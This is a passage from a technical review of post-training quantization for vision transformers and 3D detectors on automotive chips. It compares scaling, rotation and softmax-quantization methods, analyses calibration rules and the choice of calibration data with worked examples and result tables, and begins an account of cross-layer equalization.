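Dividing a channel's activations by a factor and multiplying its weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged before rounding. Suppose activations reach 100 in channel A and 1 in channel B, and the weights reach 1 for both. With a factor of 10 for A and 1 for B, an activation of 50 and a weight of 0.3 in channel A become 5 and 3, and their product is still 15. The activations now reach only 10, so channel B has about 26 levels instead of two or three. But the weights for channel A now reach 10, and because the weights for channel B share their scale, channel B's weights get a step ten times coarser.

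The factor comes from the largest activation and the largest weight in each channel:

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, both maxima become √(max|X_j| · max|W_j|), so the activations and weights in each channel are about equally hard to quantize. Xiao and colleagues found that 0.5 suited most of their language models, and used 0.75 for one with more outliers. Accuracy dropped sharply when they shifted all the difficulty to the weights. Engineers compute the factors once, from calibration data, and fold the division into the γ and β of the preceding layer normalization, so the car's chip does no extra work.

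RepQ-ViT, a 2023 method for vision transformers, uses the same identity. According to the survey, it gives every channel after layer normalization its own scale and zero-point, then converts these into one scale and zero-point for the whole layer. The conversion moves the differences between channels into the layer normalization and the next layer's weights. This is close to SmoothQuant with α = 1, so the weights have to take on all of the variation between channels.

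### Spreading outliers with a rotation

Another option is to share an outlier among all the channels. Sun and colleagues multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix R and the weights by its transpose, which cancels the effect:

xW = (xR)(RᵀW)

Rotation methods use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. It turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the range. With 256 channels, a lone outlier shrinks by a factor of 16. The technique comes from QuaRot, a 2024 method for language models.

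Layer normalization prevents the rotation R from being merged directly into the weights, because γ scales each channel differently and a rotation mixes the channels. Sun and colleagues therefore fold γ and β into the following weights and the subtraction of the mean into the preceding ones. The remaining operation divides each vector by its root-mean-square value, which a rotation doesn't change. They can then merge R into the weights on both sides before the network runs.

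With 3-bit weights and activations, adding the rotation raised the accuracy of ViT-S, a small plain vision transformer, from 60.37% to 65.04%, but raised that of Swin-S only from 76.92% to 77.63%. Swin merges neighbouring patches between stages, which prevents the full conversion, so Sun and colleagues applied the rotation only within its attention layers. That may explain the smaller gain, though Swin-S also had less accuracy to recover.

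### Attention scores, softmax and GELU

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and the heads' scores can have very different ranges. If one head produces scores up to ±300 and another up to ±3, a shared 8-bit scale needs a step of 2.4, and every score in the second head rounds to −2.4, 0 or 2.4. Each head is a separate matrix multiplication, so hardware can in principle give each one its own scale and apply it after the sum, but a tool that sets one scale for the whole array does not allow this.

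Softmax then turns the scores into fractions that sum to one. *CoQMoE* (2025), a paper on a transformer accelerator, reports that over 99% of these fractions are below 0.3, while the few near 1 carry critical information. In an image of 196 patches, the average fraction is 0.005. An 8-bit scale from 0 to 1 has a step of 0.004, so the average fraction is little more than one step, and anything below 0.002 becomes zero. At 4 bits the step is 0.067, and even the average fraction becomes zero. A smaller range would keep the small fractions but clip the large ones, which mark the patches that matter most to each other.

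Many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. GELU passes large positive values almost unchanged, but its negative outputs never go below about −0.17. If the positive values reach 6.35, a symmetric 8-bit scale has a step of 0.05, which leaves only three levels for the negative outputs.

*PTQ4ViT* (2021) gives softmax and GELU outputs two ranges each. One of the 8 bits records which range a value belongs to, and the other seven hold its size. For softmax, the coarse range covers 0 to 1 in steps of 1/128. If the fine range has a step 32 times smaller, it covers 0 to 0.031, and the average fraction of 0.005 is about 20 steps instead of one. For GELU, one range covers the negative outputs and the other the positive ones. The ratio between the two steps is always a power of two, 2^m, so the chip can add values from both ranges after a bit shift:

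a × Δ₁ + b × Δ₂ = (a + b × 2^m) × Δ₁

PTQ4ViT also changes how the software chooses the scales. The usual method is to minimize the difference between a layer's output before and after quantization. For one layer of ViT-S, this gave a scale of about 0.4 times the one that covers the full range, but the classification loss was lowest at about 0.75 times. PTQ4ViT therefore gives more weight to errors in outputs that strongly affect the loss. With both changes, ViT, DeiT and Swin classifiers lost less than 0.5% accuracy at 8 bits, compared with more than 1% using ordinary methods.

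RepQ-ViT instead spaces the softmax levels logarithmically:

q = clamp(round(−2 log₂ A), 0, 2^b − 1)

Each level is the previous one divided by 1.41. With 4 bits, the levels run from 1 down to 0.0055, which covers both the strong links and the average ones, with an error of up to about 19% in each. Multiplying by the fraction is a bit shift when q is even, but an odd q leaves a factor of √2, which the software can absorb into a scale. *Towards Accurate Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers via Error Reduction* (2024) uses the same quantizer for softmax outputs and evenly spaced levels for everything else.

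Researchers disagree about how practical these special formats are. *PTQ4ViT* describes its two ranges as efficient on existing processors because bit shifts take little computation. Sun and colleagues say the quantizers in PTQ4ViT and RepQ-ViT are hard to implement on real hardware. The second view seems safer for cars, because the matrix units of an automotive chip take plain 8-bit integers and cannot check a range flag. A supplier would therefore need confirmation from the chip maker before relying on such a format.

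A simpler remedy for GELU is to replace it with ReLU. Sun and colleagues do this, following the 2025 method APHQ-ViT, and then adjust the surrounding layers to reproduce their original outputs. The quantization levels no longer have to cover negative values, and the network also runs faster. This raised the accuracy of 3-bit ViT-S from 60.37% to 63.53%, but two of the seven classifiers did not improve.

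### Current results for vision transformers

Sun and colleagues compared their method, GLF-Q, with most of its predecessors. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly, with weights and activations at the same precision.

| Method | ViT-S, 4 bits | ViT-S, 3 bits | Swin-S, 4 bits | Swin-S, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 81.39 | 81.39 | 83.23 | 83.23 |
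| PTQ4ViT | 42.57 | 0.10 | 76.09 | 28.69 |
| RepQ-ViT | 65.05 | 0.10 | 79.45 | 0.10 |
| FIMA-Q (2025) | 76.68 | 64.09 | 81.82 | 77.26 |
| LS-ViT (2026) | 76.67 | 64.10 | 81.82 | 77.39 |
| GLF-Q (2026) | 77.82 | 67.40 | 82.01 | 78.10 |

PTQ4ViT and RepQ-ViT only choose scales. The newer FIMA-Q, LS-ViT and GLF-Q also adjust the weights, one block of layers at a time, to bring the quantized network's output closer to the original's. FIMA-Q and LS-ViT estimate how much each error in a block would affect the final loss. GLF-Q runs each quantized block's output through the rest of the original network and compares the features just before the classifier. It needs 1,024 unlabelled images and takes 19 to 63 minutes on one data-centre GPU. UQ-ViT, a 2026 method that only chooses scales and uses evenly spaced levels, reached 68.34% on 4-bit ViT-S, so most of the recent progress at low precision seems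 to come from adjusting the weights.

The gains are less clear at 8 bits. With GLF-Q, ViT-S scored 80.35%, a loss of about one point, and DeiT-S scored 79.07%, a loss of 0.8 points. FIMA-Q lost 2.2 points on ViT-S. These losses are all larger than those *PTQ4ViT* reported in 2021. The comparison is inexact because Sun and colleagues used evenly spaced levels and didn't run PTQ4ViT at 8 bits. Still, most automotive chips run 8-bit integers, so a large lead at 3 bits is little help in choosing a method for them.

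Detection results are also weaker than the classification scores suggest. With GLF-Q at 4 bits, the detector Mask R-CNN with a small Swin backbone fell from 46.0 to 39.6 mAP on COCO. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages, fell only from 50.4 to 48.8 with the same backbone, so the loss depends heavily on the rest of the detector. On Mask R-CNN with the larger Swin-S backbone, GLF-Q scored 44.3, slightly below the 44.7 of APQ-ViT, a method from 2022.

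### PETR: two signals that share one scale

PETR first extracts features from each camera image with a backbone. For each position in these features, it computes a position code, a vector that describes where the camera ray through that position runs in 3D space, and adds it to the image features. A transformer then compares learned object queries with the result and predicts 3D boxes.

Adding position codes to image features causes much of the accuracy loss. In *Q-PETR*, the position codes spanned about ±127 and the image features about ±3. An 8-bit scale that covers both needs a step of 1, so the image features round to only seven levels, the integers from −3 to 3. In the later version of the paper, Yu and colleagues give ±4 for the image features, which would mean nine levels, but put the effective number at three to five. In either case, rounding discards most of the information the backbone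 extracted from the image.

SmoothQuant and QuaRot can't fix this, because the two signals have already merged into one array. Yu and colleagues tested both on several versions of PETR. With SmoothQuant, the INT8 networks lost between 34% and 70% of their mAP.

The large codes come from one step in their computation. PETR takes several points along each ray, scales their coordinates to between 0 and 1 within the region around the car, and applies the inverse sigmoid function:

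v̂ = ln(v / (1 − v))

The inverse sigmoid turns a coordinate of 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 2.2. Points outside the region get coordinates of 0 or 1, where the function would be infinite, so a small constant limits its output to about ±11.5. Two fully connected layers then enlarge the values further.

Yu and colleagues replaced this computation with one that takes a single point on each ray, at a depth of 30 metres. For each of the three axes, the network learns three anchor vectors at fixed positions, and the code for a coordinate is a weighted average of the two nearest anchors. An average can't exceed the larger of the values it combines, so the codes stay small without the inverse sigmoid. After the final layers, the codes span ±29.7, which is still seven times the range of the image features but leaves those features about 35 levels.

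### Quantizing the input of softmax

PETR's attention scores also cover a very wide range. Yu and colleagues use a quantization step of 5 as a typical example. If three scores are 12, 10 and 3, softmax turns them into fractions of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0001. With a step of 5, the scores round to 10, 10 and 5, and the fractions become 0.50, 0.50 and 0.003. The query's attention is now split equally between two places when it should be concentrated on one.

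Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so software normally subtracts the largest score first to keep the exponentials from overflowing. Yu and colleagues quantize after this subtraction. The scores become 0, −2 and −9. Because e⁻²⁰ is about two billionths, scores below −20 contribute almost nothing, and the scale only has to cover −20 to 0. The step shrinks to about 0.16, and the fractions are within half a percentage point of the correct ones.

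In a test with every other part of PETR in floating point, quantizing the scores before the subtraction cut mAP from 31.42 to 13.79, while quantizing them afterwards left it unchanged. Cutting the range to −10 lowered mAP to 29.33, and cutting it to −1 made the detector useless.

The exponential is also hard to compute on integer hardware, as are GELU and similar functions. Chips often replace them with a lookup table and interpolate between its entries. A table with 256 entries, one for each 8-bit input, reproduced PETR's accuracy exactly, while one with 128 entries lost 0.37 mAP. Yu and colleagues save memory on the chip by using two small tables in sequence. The first maps the input to a position in the second, and assigns more positions to the parts where the function curves steeply. Two tables of 64 entries lost no accuracy and two of 32 lost 0.06 mAP, but two of 16 were far too small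 and reduced mAP to 17.36.

### What the PETR repair requires

The table shows mAP in percent on nuScenes for four PETR-family models. Both INT8 columns use QuaRot. The repaired versions use the new position code and quantize the scores after the subtraction.

| Detector | Original, FP32 | Original, INT8 | Repaired, FP32 | Repaired, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 31.42 | 22.81 | 31.49 | 31.46 |
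| PETRv2 | 41.00 | 19.20 | 41.86 | 41.69 |
| MV2d-T | 45.30 | 28.17 | 46.38 | 46.25 |
| StreamPETR | 49.51 | 19.97 | 50.48 | 50.12 |

The repaired detectors lost up to 1.25 points when SmoothQuant was used in place of QuaRot. On a desktop GPU, the INT8 version of PETR ran at 27.6 frames per second, compared with 7.1 in FP32, and used 1.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 4.8. Yu and colleagues give no timing for an automotive chip.

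The paper's mAP figures are more dependable than its NDS figures. For StreamPETR quantized with SmoothQuant, Yu and colleagues report an NDS of 35.66, but calculating NDS from the mAP and error terms they report gives 39.6.

The new position code changes the architecture, so the detector has to be trained to use it, even though Yu and colleagues present the method as post-training quantization. They trained for 24 epochs (passes through the labelled training data) on four RTX 4090 GPUs, and describe the resources needed as comparable to those for quantization-aware training. Only the last step, which sets the scales from 32 images, is applied to an already trained network. The redesigned detector reached 31.46 mAP, while quantization-aware training of the original PETR reached 30.3 after 24 epochs and had not improved after 36.

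A supplier that receives a finished PETR can't use the new code, but can change where the scores are quantized. The benefit of that change alone is uncertain. When Yu and colleagues left the softmax input in floating point and quantized the rest of the original PETR with QuaRot, mAP was 27.10, about 86% of the original score. Quantizing after the subtraction was lossless on its own, so it seems likely to give a similar result. Their other tests are too inconsistent to show precisely how much of the loss comes from the softmax input. Quantizing only that input gave 13.79, yet quantizing the whole network with SmoothQuant gave a higher score, 20.67, which suggests that the settings differed.

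### DETR: either half fails alone

Shin tested DETR using ONNX Runtime, a widely used open-source tool, and 5,000 COCO images. The weights had per-channel scales, and the activations had per-tensor scales. The result was similar on a Jetson Orin, where mAP fell from 0.4237 to 0.2383. The drop was largest for small objects, at 77% to 85%.

Shin found little evidence that attention caused DETR's accuracy loss. Leaving all 36 multiplications that compute attention scores in floating point raised mAP only from 0.2402 to 0.2438. Engineers often exempt softmax, layer normalization and GELU from quantization as well, but that would have made no difference here because the tool already left softmax and layer normalization unquantized, and DETR contains no GELU.

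Shin then quantized each half separately. Quantizing only the backbone lowered mAP to 0.2653, as described earlier. Quantizing only the transformer to INT8 lowered it to 0.2391, slightly below the score with both halves quantized. The two separate losses add up to almost twice the loss from quantizing both halves together. Perhaps quantizing either half makes the network miss largely the same objects, such as small ones, but Shin didn't check this.

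The backbone result is surprising because ResNet-50 loses only about 0.2 points as an 8-bit classifier, yet quantizing a backbone of the same design reduced the detector's mAP by 37%. Shin attributes both failures to how the tool chose activation ranges. The tool used the smallest and largest values in 100 calibration images, so a single unusual image could widen the range and make the quantization steps coarser for all the others. The images also had different sizes.

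Results from the other vendor's tool, made by the chip maker DEEPX, support this explanation. The tool smoothed the ranges with a moving average, used images of one size, and caused no accuracy loss, even though it quantized slightly more of the network than ONNX Runtime did in the backbone test, including the first attention block. In simulation, SmoothQuant recovered 59.9% of DETR's loss, which also suggests that activation ranges were a large part of the problem. It recovered only about 9% on the Jetson, because the INT8 version that Shin could build there quantized only the fully connected layers.

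Shin reached this conclusion by elimination. The two tools also differed in their test images and the rest of their software, and Shin didn't rerun ONNX Runtime with only the rule for choosing ranges changed. If that change restored the backbone's accuracy, much of DETR's collapse would be a calibration fault that could affect a convolutional network just as badly.

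## How does calibration set the number range, and how does it fail?

Calibration sets the activation ranges that Shin blamed for DETR's loss of accuracy. These ranges depend on the rule used to choose them and on the sample images.

### From sample images to a scale

Calibration usually works as follows:

1. The engineers choose the calibration images and prepare them exactly as the car's software would, with the same size, cropping and normalization.
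2. The software runs the floating-point network on these images. For each activation array, it records the smallest and largest values or a histogram of all the values.
3. A rule turns this record into a range, which may be narrower than the one observed.
4. The range fixes the scale.
5. The engineers test the quantized network on labelled images from outside the calibration set.

Often only the last step measures accuracy, so a poor range can go unnoticed until then.

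### Four rules and one small histogram

The min-max rule, used in Shin's DETR test, covers every observed value, including outliers. A percentile rule excludes a fixed share of the largest values, such as the top 0.01%. The least-squared-error rule tries many ranges and keeps the one with the smallest average squared difference between the original and quantized values.

Entropy calibration, a method from NVIDIA's TensorRT conversion software, compares histograms instead. For each possible limit, the software takes the original histogram up to that limit and adds all larger values to the last bin. This gives a distribution P. It then takes the same bins without the added values, merges them into the available levels (128 for the positive half of INT8), and spreads each level's count back over the non-empty bins it came from. This gives a distribution Q. The software keeps the limit with the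 smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as Q becomes a worse description of P.

Suppose a layer outputs 1,000 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 7:

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 900 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This example uses a quantizer with only four levels to keep the arithmetic short. With a limit of 3, the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the small values are exact and the ten 7s become 3s. With a limit of 7, the levels are 0, 2.33, 4.67 and 7. The 7s are exact, but the 1s round to 0, and the 2s and 3s become 2.33.

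Min-max calibration gives a limit of 7. Minimizing squared error also gives 7, because the squared errors add up to 67 with that limit and 160 with a limit of 3. Entropy calibration gives 3, because the divergence between P and Q is 0.004 with a limit of 3 and 0.44 with a limit of 7. With a limit of 3, P is 0.90, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, and Q is 0.909, 0.061, 0.020 and 0.010. With a limit of 7, the values 0 and 1 share a level, so Q assigns 0.48 to each instead of 0.90 and 0.06. A percentile rule gives a limit of 3 at the 99th percentile and 7 at the 99.9th.

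The KL divergence does not depend on how far a value moves. A 7 clipped to 3 adds as much to it as a 4 clipped to 3, though its squared error is 16 times as large. The many zeros also affect the result. Without them, the divergence is 0.033 for a limit of 3 and 0.017 for a limit of 7, so entropy calibration would keep the full range.

Clipping is often the better choice on camera images. *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the rules over 50 runs, each with a different random calibration set. For a small 4-bit classifier, accuracy was 88.1% with least squared error, 87.0% with entropy and 79.6% with min-max. The choice of rule matters less when there are more levels. For a 6-bit MobileNetV2, accuracies with the three rules were within half a point of each other.

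A large enough outlier can make even 8 bits too few for min-max calibration. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) quantized FlashOcc, a camera network that predicts which parts of the space around the car are occupied. The largest activation in the stage that gathers image features into a bird's-eye view was 206.6, while 99.9% were below about 6.0. Min-max calibration, the only rule their AMD accelerator supports, left most activations with about five levels. Que and colleagues therefore capped the activations at 32 before calibrating, which allows roughly 24 levels for values up to 6. With only the bird's-eye-view stage quantized, the network scored 31.6 mIoU, compared with 32.19 in floating point.

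### Lidar detectors and the empty grid

Clipping can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *LiDAR-PTQ*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) quantized CenterPoint, a detector that sorts lidar points into a grid seen from above and runs convolutions on it. In the CenterPoint-Pillar version, each grid cell is a vertical column. Only about 10% of the columns contain lidar points, so about 90% of the grid is zeros. The grid has 1,504 × 1,504 cells, each 0.1 metres wide, so a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide fills 800 of them, or about one in 2,800.

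They tested the detector on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data. The score is a version of mAP that also takes account of each object's heading, and it includes objects with only a single lidar point. The floating-point detector scored 60.32. In INT8, it scored 52.91 with min-max and 21.65 with entropy calibration. (The vehicle and pedestrian scores for entropy average 20.65, so the published 21.65 may be a typing error.)

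The loss grew with distance. The table shows the scores for vehicles, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Distance | Floating point | INT8, min-max | INT8, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 88.77 | 87.14 (−1.8%) | 60.03 (−32.4%) |
| 30 to 50 m | 65.23 | 57.49 (−11.9%) | 22.46 (−65.6%) |
| Beyond 50 m | 38.09 | 22.98 (−39.7%) | 5.90 (−84.5%) |

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so the vehicles it stops detecting first are the ones it most needs to detect early.

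Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why entropy calibration fails. First, as in the small histogram, zeros from empty cells dominate the count, so the rule sets a low limit and clips the larger values, which describe the objects. Second, a lidar network's inputs include point coordinates, which grow with distance from the car. The activation range therefore depends on distance, and a low limit removes information about distant objects in particular.

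Empty cells can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues also tested FSD, a detector whose histograms shouldn't fill with zeros from empty cells because it is sparse throughout. Entropy calibration cut its score from 70.94 to 9.44, a larger drop than CenterPoint-Pillar's, while min-max calibration left it at 69.37. ReLU may still have produced many zeros, but this result fits the second reason better than the first.

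Min-max calibration covers the full range of the calibration data, so clipping doesn't explain its losses either. CenterPoint-Pillar lost 39.7% of its score for distant vehicles with min-max, and most of that loss must come from coarse steps. Distant vehicles return few lidar points, so perhaps the model was barely detecting them before quantization.

### How LiDAR-PTQ recovers the accuracy

LiDAR-PTQ starts from the min-max range and adds three corrections. The table shows the score of the INT8 CenterPoint-Pillar after each one.

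| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Min-max | 52.91 |
| Search for a better scale | 58.39 |
| Match the final detections | 59.40 |
| Adaptive rounding | 60.12 |
| Floating point | 60.32 |

For each array, the search tries a series of scales around the min-max scale and keeps the one with the least squared error. This recovers about three quarters of the loss. The search can clip a few extreme values, but unlike entropy calibration, it accounts for how far quantization moves each value.

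The next correction compares detections. The software quantizes one layer, passes its output through the rest of the floating-point network, and adjusts the scales to reduce the difference between the result and the original detector's output. It uses the original detector's confident boxes in place of human labels, which focuses the comparison on places where there are objects. In the last correction, adaptive rounding, the software chooses whether to round each weight up or down.

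The voxel version of CenterPoint, which divides space into small 3D boxes, scored 65.18 after all three corrections, compared with 65.25 in floating point. Both versions scored about the same as they did with quantization-aware training. The procedure used 256 unlabelled lidar frames. For the pillar version, it took 2.75 GPU-hours, compared with 93.82 for quantization-aware training. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the speed rose from 38.4 to 113.4 frames per second.

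Zhou and colleagues left some layers in floating point, including the first and last. In the pillar version, one of these layers reads the raw coordinates, which run to about 100 metres in each direction with an accuracy of 0.01 metres. Representing them at that accuracy would take about 20,000 levels, and INT8 has 256.

In *Inlier-Centric Post-Training Quantization for Object Detection Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reimplemented LiDAR-PTQ for the voxel version of CenterPoint, tested it on nuScenes, and found a larger loss than Zhou and colleagues had reported. At 8 bits, mAP fell from 56.3 to 54.4, compared with 56.6 to 56.5 in the earlier test. Kim and colleagues used 64 calibration samples instead of 256, and their code may differ from the original in other ways. Still, it would be unwise to assume without testing that the method is lossless on a new detector. Work has since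 moved to lower precision, and *Point4Bit* presents a 4-bit method for voxel-based detectors.

### Choosing ranges by their effect on detections

Different layers of one detector can need different rules. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Post-Training Quantization on Object Detection with Task Loss-Guided Lp Metric*, varied how heavily large errors count:

L_p = (Σ |x − x̂|^p)^(1/p)

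With p = 2, minimizing this is the same as minimizing squared error. A higher p gives more weight to the largest errors, which are usually clipping errors, so it gives a wider range. The table shows how many points of mAP the detector RetinaNet lost when the output of just one layer was quantized to 4 bits.

| Rule | Early layer: scale | Early layer: mAP lost | Late layer: scale | Late layer: mAP lost |
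|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.108 | 2.14 | 0.225 | 3.17 |
| L2 | 0.189 | 0.63 | 0.346 | 0.10 |
| L3 | 0.210 | 0.45 | 0.427 | 0.21 |
| L4 | 0.270 | 0.49 | 0.498 | 0.25 |
| Min-max | 0.347 | 6.00 | 0.507 | 0.30 |

Min-max lowered accuracy by 6 points in the early layer but did almost no harm in the late one. Niu and colleagues explain that the early layer helps to detect small objects, which the model misses if the rule clips large activations to the same value as small ones. The late layer detects large objects and tolerates more clipping.

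The DetPTQ method chooses p separately for each block of layers. It tries eight values from 1 to 4.5, finds the best scales for each, and passes the quantized block's output through the rest of the floating-point detector. It then keeps the value of p that produces class scores and boxes closest to those of the original detector. This takes much less computation than running the whole detector for every possible scale.

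Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 38.46 mAP in floating point. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it scored 37.04 using scales chosen by DetPTQ and 35.35 using scales that minimized squared error. At the same precision, the lidar detector PointPillars also did better with DetPTQ. Its 3D score for moderately difficult objects in the KITTI driving dataset fell from 64.48 to 63.89 with DetPTQ and to 62.04 with QDrop. Niu and colleagues left the detection head in floating point and did not test 8-bit weights with 8-bit activations, the usual format in a car.

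InlierQ, by Kim and colleagues, instead chooses the range using only the positions that matter for detection. A detector often produces a heatmap of how likely each position is to contain an object. For every pixel or voxel in a layer, InlierQ calculates how strongly a small change there would affect the heatmap's highest peaks. It then fits two overlapping bell curves to these sensitivities and treats positions that probably belong to the more sensitive of the two groups as inliers, and the rest as background. It sets the range from the inliers, then refines the range to reduce the quantization error on them.

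The table shows mAP for four detectors. BRECQ is an earlier method that makes no distinction between objects and background.

| Detector | Floating point | 8 bits, BRECQ | 8 bits, InlierQ | 4 bits, BRECQ | 4 bits, InlierQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (camera, 2D) | 39.0 | 38.9 | 39.0 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (camera, 2D) | 37.9 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| DETR3D (cameras, 3D) | 33.8 | 33.5 | 33.6 | 24.8 | 26.4 |
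| CenterPoint (lidar, 3D) | 56.3 | 54.4 | 54.7 | 43.4 | 46.6 |

At 8 bits, the gain is at most 0.3 points. When Kim and colleagues calibrated the 4-bit CenterPoint on the background positions alone, it scored 45.7, only 0.9 points less than with the inliers. They note that the two groups have similar ranges. Separating objects from background may therefore not be what helps most, even at 4 bits. Much of the gain over BRECQ probably comes from measuring error by its effect on the heatmap, which is closer to what DetPTQ does.

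### Entropy calibration on NVIDIA's DLA

*Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* describes a failure of entropy calibration on the Deep Learning Accelerator (DLA) of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a block for neural networks that is separate from the GPU. The network was a ResNet-34 that answers two yes-or-no questions about a person in an image. Its accuracy was 94.5% in floating point and 75% in INT8 with entropy calibration. With plain ReLU in place of ReLU6, accuracy on the two questions was 69% and 66%. According to the paper, entropy calibration set the limits too low, so large activations were clipped to 127 in one layer after another.

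Setting the ranges by hand, based on the network's structure, raised accuracy to 94.0% without any calibration images. The normalized input pixels lie within about ±2.5, so the input range was ±4. Values can exceed ReLU6's cap of 6 just before that function or where two branches are added, so the range between layers was ±8. The output range was ±1.

The method would be harder to apply to a detector. A yes-or-no answer with a threshold of 0.5 depends only on the sign of the raw score, so clipping that score to ±1 can't change the answer, but clipping a box coordinate would move the box. Plain ReLU also has no upper limit, so the engineers would have to base the ranges on observed values, which is again a form of calibration.

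The result is also weak evidence that the DLA is at fault, because the same entropy-calibrated network was not tested on the GPU. Entropy calibration worked on the DLA when quantization-aware training followed it, with an accuracy of 94.5%. The fault may therefore lie in how TensorRT calculated the limits. Whichever is at fault, comparing the result with a simple set of hand-derived ranges is an easy way to detect failed calibration.

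### How many calibration images are enough?

A few dozen images are often enough to set the scales. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, a 6-bit MobileNetV2 averaged 70.0% accuracy when calibrated on a single image and 70.2% with 32 or 1,024 images. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.38 points with one image to 0.06 with 32, and did not fall further with more images.

Accuracy on individual classes was less stable, varying by 1.1 to 2.8 points for the ten classes listed even with 1,024 calibration images. Yuan and colleagues conclude that post-training quantization is unreliable for single classes, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so one changed answer changes a class's accuracy by 2 points. Their CIFAR-10 results are more informative because that dataset has 1,000 test images per class. At 4 bits with 1,024 calibration images, the standard deviation on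 CIFAR-10 was 0.17 points for average accuracy and 0.36 to 0.77 points for single classes.

Larger calibration sets help more at low precision. *PTQ4SAM3* (2026) tested the segmentation model SAM 3 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. On one benchmark, the model's overlap score was 57.2 with 8 calibration images, 62.1 with 32, 63.5 with 128 and 64.2 with 1,024. *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026) found that a 4-bit ViT-S kept improving up to about 10,000 images. Methods that also adjust the weights can use more data because they have far more numbers to fit than methods that only choose scales.

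The number of calibration images varies widely in current practice. *Accelerating Vision Transformers on Brain Processing Unit* (2026) used about 100 images and min-max calibration with the tools for Horizon's chips. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) used 1,024 images from the driving dataset BDD100K. With min-max, extra samples can widen the range but never narrow it, and *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* found that fewer samples can help a lidar detector.

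### Which scenes belong in the calibration set?

The choice of calibration images has little effect on average accuracy. *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) calibrated image classifiers on natural images unlike their training data and found no significant drop in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues drew half of their calibration images from a single class. This hardly changed average accuracy, but it did change accuracy on some classes, and adding images of a class didn't reliably improve accuracy on that class. Replacing part of the set with random noise lowered average accuracy somewhat and accuracy on some classes much more.

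This makes it hard to know how to treat rare road users. A random sample contains few of them. BDD100K has about 714,000 labelled cars and 3,000 motorcycles, so 1,024 random images would include roughly 10,000 cars and 40 motorcycles, and 100 images would include about four motorcycles. *Quantized Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2025), which studies a network that reconstructs 3D scenes, recommends dividing the data into groups, sampling each in proportion to how common it is, and removing outliers. That should represent typical driving well, but removing outliers could discard the unusual scenes in which detection matters most.

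Alternatively, the calibration set can deliberately include rare cases. *CrowdCC* (2026) does something similar for networks that count people in crowds. It sorts images into ten groups by the number of people, draws equally from each, and adds the largest images and those with extreme shapes. For a car, the groups could be combinations of weather, light and road type, with extra scenes containing cyclists, motorcycles and distant pedestrians.

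The calibration rule determines how much a rare scene affects the number range. With min-max, one frame with glare can set the range for all scenes. With entropy calibration, the same frame would have almost no influence, because its values are a tiny share of the histogram. With least squared error, its influence depends on the number of extreme values and their size. Adding 50 night scenes to the calibration set could therefore change the scales a lot or hardly at all, and engineers can only find out by comparing the scales and testing the network on labelled night scenes.

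Activations can also drift from their calibrated ranges once the car is on the road. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) measured how often a vision transformer used each integer level. Corrupting the images shifted this distribution. Recalibrating while the network ran moved it back towards the original, by 58.9% for random noise, while five other adaptation methods left the shift unchanged or increased it. But a car that recalibrated itself while driving would no longer run exactly the network its engineers tested.

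Accuracy can drop in unusual conditions for reasons other than calibration. Que and colleagues' quantized network scored 30.26 mIoU by day, 29.80 in rain and 16.76 at night. When they varied the cap on the activations from 16 to 64, the night score changed by at most 0.7 points. They attribute the loss at night to the backbone, so a better range wouldn't fix it. None of these studies calibrated a driving detector only on clear daytime scenes and then tested it at night, so they don't show how much accuracy the detector would lose with such a one-sided calibration set.

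## How can a trained network be corrected without retraining?

Calibration chooses the number ranges without changing the weights. Engineers can also adjust a trained network's weights and biases to reduce the accuracy lost to rounding. This requires no labels and at most a few thousand images. The best-known methods appeared between 2019 and 2023. The simplest rescales the weights and needs no images. The most elaborate compares the network's final predictions before and after quantization, and takes an hour or more on a GPU.

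### Cross-layer equalization

The MobileNets fail with a shared weight scale because some channels have much larger weights than others. In 2019, Nagel and colleagues evened out the channels using a property of ReLU:

ReLU(s·x) = s·ReLU(x), for any s > 0

If engineers divide a channel's weights and bias by s, its output after ReLU becomes s times smaller. Multiplying the next layer's weights for this channel by s restores the original result. For all channels at once,

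W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂S) · ReLU(S⁻¹W₁x + S⁻¹b₁)

where S is a diagonal matrix with one factor per channel. The floating-point output is the same whatever the factors are, so engineers can choose them to suit the quantizer. If a channel's largest weight is r₁ in the first layer and r₂ in the next, rescaling changes these to r₁/s and s·r₂. The two are equal when

s = √(r₁ / r₂)

and both are then √(r₁r₂). SmoothQuant later used the same balance between activations and weights.

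In the earlier example, channel A's weights reached 12.7 and channel B's were 0.12, 0.04 and −0.03. Suppose the next layer's weights reach 0.127 for channel A and 1.33 for channel B.

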